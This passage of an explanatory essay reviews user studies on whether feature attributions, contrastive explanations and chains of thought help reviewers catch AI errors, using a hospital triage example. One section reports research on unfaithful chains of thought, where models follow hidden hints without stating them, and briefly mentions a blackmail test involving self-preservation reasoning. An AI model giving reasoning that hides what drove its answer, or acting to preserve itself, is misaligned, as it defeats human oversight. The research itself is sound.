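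*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) convincingly explains why this happens. Participants thought aloud while deciding whether to follow an AI. They overruled it when they had a strong view of the right answer, when the explanation cited features that made no sense to them, or when something suggested that the AI was unreliable. Feature attributions made people less sure of their own answers and gave them no clear way to judge whether the AI was reliable.

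A contrast might at least make it easier to notice a feature that makes no sense. In the rheumatology letter, the ordinary attribution ranks the swollen joints first, and a doctor has no reason to object to that. The contrast points to "when convenient", which she can object to immediately.

Written explanations can be worse than attributions. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared them in a simulated clinical setting with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Clinicians relied far too heavily on the AI when they saw written explanations, though these could help when shown together with heat maps. Explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice, which isn't the case when a model writes a good justification for a bad answer.

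Newer trials have also tested whether explanations help people understand a model in general. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI. One group saw feature scores, and another saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single changed value, such as a floor area of 120 square metres. A third group saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range, such as 110 to 135 square metres. A fourth saw no explanation.

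Only the group with intervals estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations, and the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. Participants then guessed what the AI would predict for new houses, and no kind of explanation improved their guesses. When they could choose between their own estimate and the AI's, those who had seen intervals chose the AI's more often. That was sensible because the AI was usually more accurate, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a bad estimate.

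In an earlier experiment with 127 people, reported in *Features of Explainability* (2022), counterfactuals did help people predict a simple AI system's decisions, compared with no explanation. But they worked no better than explanations that stated the causes of a decision, even though people trusted the counterfactuals more.

A model's explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their ability to predict its answers. When Hong and Roth showed 28 people GPT-4's explanations of its own answers, the share of its later answers they predicted correctly rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In Yin and Neubig's test with graduate students, contrastive attributions improved predictions by about 4 percentage points over no explanation. This gain is slightly larger, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to mean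 much.

### The cost of checking an answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that an explanation helps people make better decisions only when they can use it to verify the answer, which would explain many of these disappointing results. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people will verify an answer only if the effort is low enough. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes this as weighing mental effort against benefits, a balance that designers can shift.

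We can write the balance as a rule. Checking is worth the effort if:

(chance the label is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals it) × (cost of a missed error) > cost of checking

Suppose a reviewer believes that 10 per cent of labels are wrong and that rereading the letter would reveal 60 per cent of the errors. If a missed error is as bad as losing 50 minutes of her time, rereading is worth 0.10 × 0.60 × 50 = 3 minutes of her time. It takes five minutes, so she accepts the label without checking. A contrastive explanation that points her to the morning stiffness, the blood tests and the polite phrase might cut the check to one minute, which would make it worth doing.

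But an explanation can also change how likely she thinks the label is to be wrong. If a fluent argument for "routine" convinces her that the chance is only 1 per cent, a check is worth only 18 seconds of her time. This would explain how a one-sided explanation can lower the catch rate even when it contains everything she needs to find the mistake.

Vasconcelos et al. tested the argument with people who solved mazes with an AI's help. In the hard version, 85 people saw only the AI's answer, 85 also saw a highlighted explanation and 85 a written one. Another 31 saw explanations designed to make any mistake as obvious as possible. People overrelied on the AI less when the explanation made its mistakes easier to see. The researchers found no lower limit to this effect, because people don't follow an answer they know is wrong.

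This is good evidence for the argument, but mazes suit it unusually well, because anyone who looks at the right spot can see that a suggested route runs through a wall. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so they knew where the mistakes were. The triage model can highlight "when convenient", but whether morning stiffness should outweigh a normal blood test is a medical judgement that no display can make obvious.

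Easier checking also can't fully explain why some explanations help. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Explanations with parts left out reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, although they gave people more work. Lee and Chew's participants also took longer with counterfactuals, at 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. Both results suggest that some explanations help by prompting people to think, at least in tasks where thinking is likely to reveal the error.

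*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust is high. It cites earlier trials in which such reasons reduced overreliance more than explanations that supported the AI's answer. A triage department using this approach would show a reviewer the case for "urgent" only when she has been accepting one label after another.

### Finding mistakes in a chain of thought

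A chain of thought ought to make checking cheaper, because the reader can go through it one step at a time. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well 50 people could find mistakes in reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats. Apart from a direct answer, these were:

- a simple step-by-step chain;
- one chain chosen by majority vote from several, shown with the level of agreement;
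- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller problems; and
- a general template applied to the question.

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, then planted a single mistake in each of 42 pieces of reasoning. Participants had to decide whether each piece contained a mistake and, if so, where.

| Format | Preferred by | Mistakes located | False alarms |
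|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Simple chain | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Chain chosen by vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan and execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people located only slightly more than half of the mistakes in it. They were best at locating mistakes in the simple chain. They did almost as well when the question was broken into smaller problems, but they also saw more mistakes that weren't there.

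These percentages come from very few judgements, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. The false alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent match 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The mistakes also differed between formats. For the questions about facts, the researchers could plant mistakes only in the smaller problems and the templates. None of the formats was contrastive, so the study can't show whether a comparison with the runner-up would have done better than the simple chain.

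In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to ordinary reading. Each of 800 people read one chain of thought about whether the behaviour in a scene was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Flaw in the chain | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
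| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Confident wording, such as "definitely", reduced the odds of people reporting an error by about 39 per cent but did not change their trust in the system. People who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report an error.

The low figure for missing steps matters for contrastive questions because ignoring an alternative is a kind of omission. If the triage model's chain of thought covers the symptoms and ends with "routine" without mentioning "urgent", every sentence may be true, leaving the reviewer nothing to object to. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered chains from six models.

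Real chains of thought can be far longer than the ones in Lim and colleagues' study, which had about four steps. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 chains that averaged 156 sentences. A chain of that length would take about ten minutes to read, at 15 words a sentence and 240 words a minute. They built a tool that marks suspect sentences and draws lines from each to the earlier sentences it depends on.

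The tool marked 80 per cent of the sentences that human annotators considered wrong, but only 31 per cent of its marks were correct. When asked to judge each sentence, GPT-5 found 66 per cent of the wrong ones, and 43 per cent of its marks were correct. Sixteen people who tried the tool gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. No comparison group worked from plain text, so we can't tell how many more errors the tool would help people catch.

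Finding a wrong step in a chain of thought also doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is wrong. One chain in Chen and colleagues' study contained several arithmetic mistakes that the model later corrected. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose relationship between whether a chain was correct and whether its answer was correct.

In their own trial, the chain of thought seems to have been most useful for judging the AI's answers when people didn't find it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached them. In those cases, people accepted 36 per cent of the answers and judged 67 per cent correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87 per cent and judged 56 per cent correctly.

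### Whether the chain shows what drove the answer

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint must have influenced it, so a faithful chain would mention the hint. Palod and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Yanda Chen and colleagues and by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, as evidence that models' chains are not always faithful.

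An unfaithful chain of thought can still affect the answer. When Macar and colleagues removed a hint that a model had followed without mentioning it, the model's earlier reasoning still led it towards the same wrong answer. A reader couldn't have seen from that reasoning that the hint had shaped it. In their blackmail test, by contrast, the sentences about self-preservation looked like the motive but had little effect.

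A reviewer with a contrastive question also needs to know whether the model ever seriously considered the alternatives in its chain of thought. Chen and colleagues describe a question about the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season. DeepSeek-R1 collected facts about one candidate, Roy White, then dropped him without comparing him with the others. A reader skimming the chain could easily have assumed that the model had considered White and ruled him out. Elsewhere in the same chain, the model wrote that it wasn't sure of a statistic and later treated it as established.

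Sampling continuations from different points in the chain, as in the search for forking tokens, can show whether the model could still have chosen another option. Suppose the triage model writes three sentences about "urgent". If only 1 per cent of continuations end in "urgent", whether sampled from just before or just after those sentences, the model had effectively made its choice before it began to discuss the alternative. A chain may also never mention "urgent" even though 40 per cent of the continuations from its first line end in that answer.

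Nobody seems to have measured how often the alternatives in a chain of thought are ones the model might still choose. Testing this requires the original text, because the tester has to cut the reasoning off at a chosen sentence and let the model continue. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the actual chain, so a hospital that uses one of their models can't run the test.

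Counterfactual explanations and stated reasons for rejecting an alternative are easier to test. The hospital only has to send the model two changed inputs, one with the relevant change and one with an irrelevant change for comparison, as Rastogi did.

### The evidence side by side

The table compares the three kinds of explanation. "Feature attribution" here means the ordinary kind, which explains an output without a foil.

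| | Contrastive explanation | Feature attribution | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text output to test changed inputs; internal values to divide up the logit difference | Internal values for most methods; output probabilities for erasing words | The original reasoning text |
| Computing cost | One extra reply if the model explains itself; up to thousands of runs for a search | One backward pass, or one run for each erased word | Nothing extra if the model already reasons; about 30 million tokens to test every sentence of a long chain |
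| Time for the reader | 75 seconds per decision for an attribution plus counterfactuals (Lee and Chew) | 57 seconds per decision (Lee and Chew) | About ten minutes for 156 sentences |
| How to check faithfulness | Make the change it names and see whether the output becomes the foil; compare with an irrelevant change | Mask the top-scoring words and compare with masking random words | Add a hint and see whether the chain mentions it; replace sentences and sample again |
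| Catch rates | 42%, the same as for one-sided explanations (Buçinca and colleagues); 53% for arguments for and against, compared with 46% for the answer alone (Palod and colleagues) | No reliable gain in accuracy (Cau and Spano) | 46%, the same as for the answer alone (Palod and colleagues) |

The catch rates from different trials don't show which kind of explanation is best. People caught about half of the AI's errors in Palod and colleagues' trial, which used exam problems, and fewer than a quarter in Cau and Spano's, which used loan applications. The difference in tasks probably explains more of this gap than the difference in explanations. The AI was also wrong in half of the cases in the first trial and three eighths in the second, which may have made people in the first more suspicious.

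The studies of chains of thought also measured different things. Palod and colleagues counted rejected answers, Lim and colleagues counted correctly located steps, and Park and colleagues counted reports that something was wrong. Reviewers who find a planted mistake in a four-step chain 95 per cent of the time therefore might not reject 95 per cent of wrong labels.

It is safer to compare each display with the answer alone in the same trial. Even then, the result may not carry over to newer models, because people in these studies judged reasoning only from language models released before 2026.

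A department could run its own comparison on past letters whose correct labels it knows. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 45 to 55 per cent, it would need about 390 judgements of wrong labels from each group of reviewers, roughly four times as many as in Palod and colleagues' trial. It would need even more judgements if each reviewer judged many letters, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.
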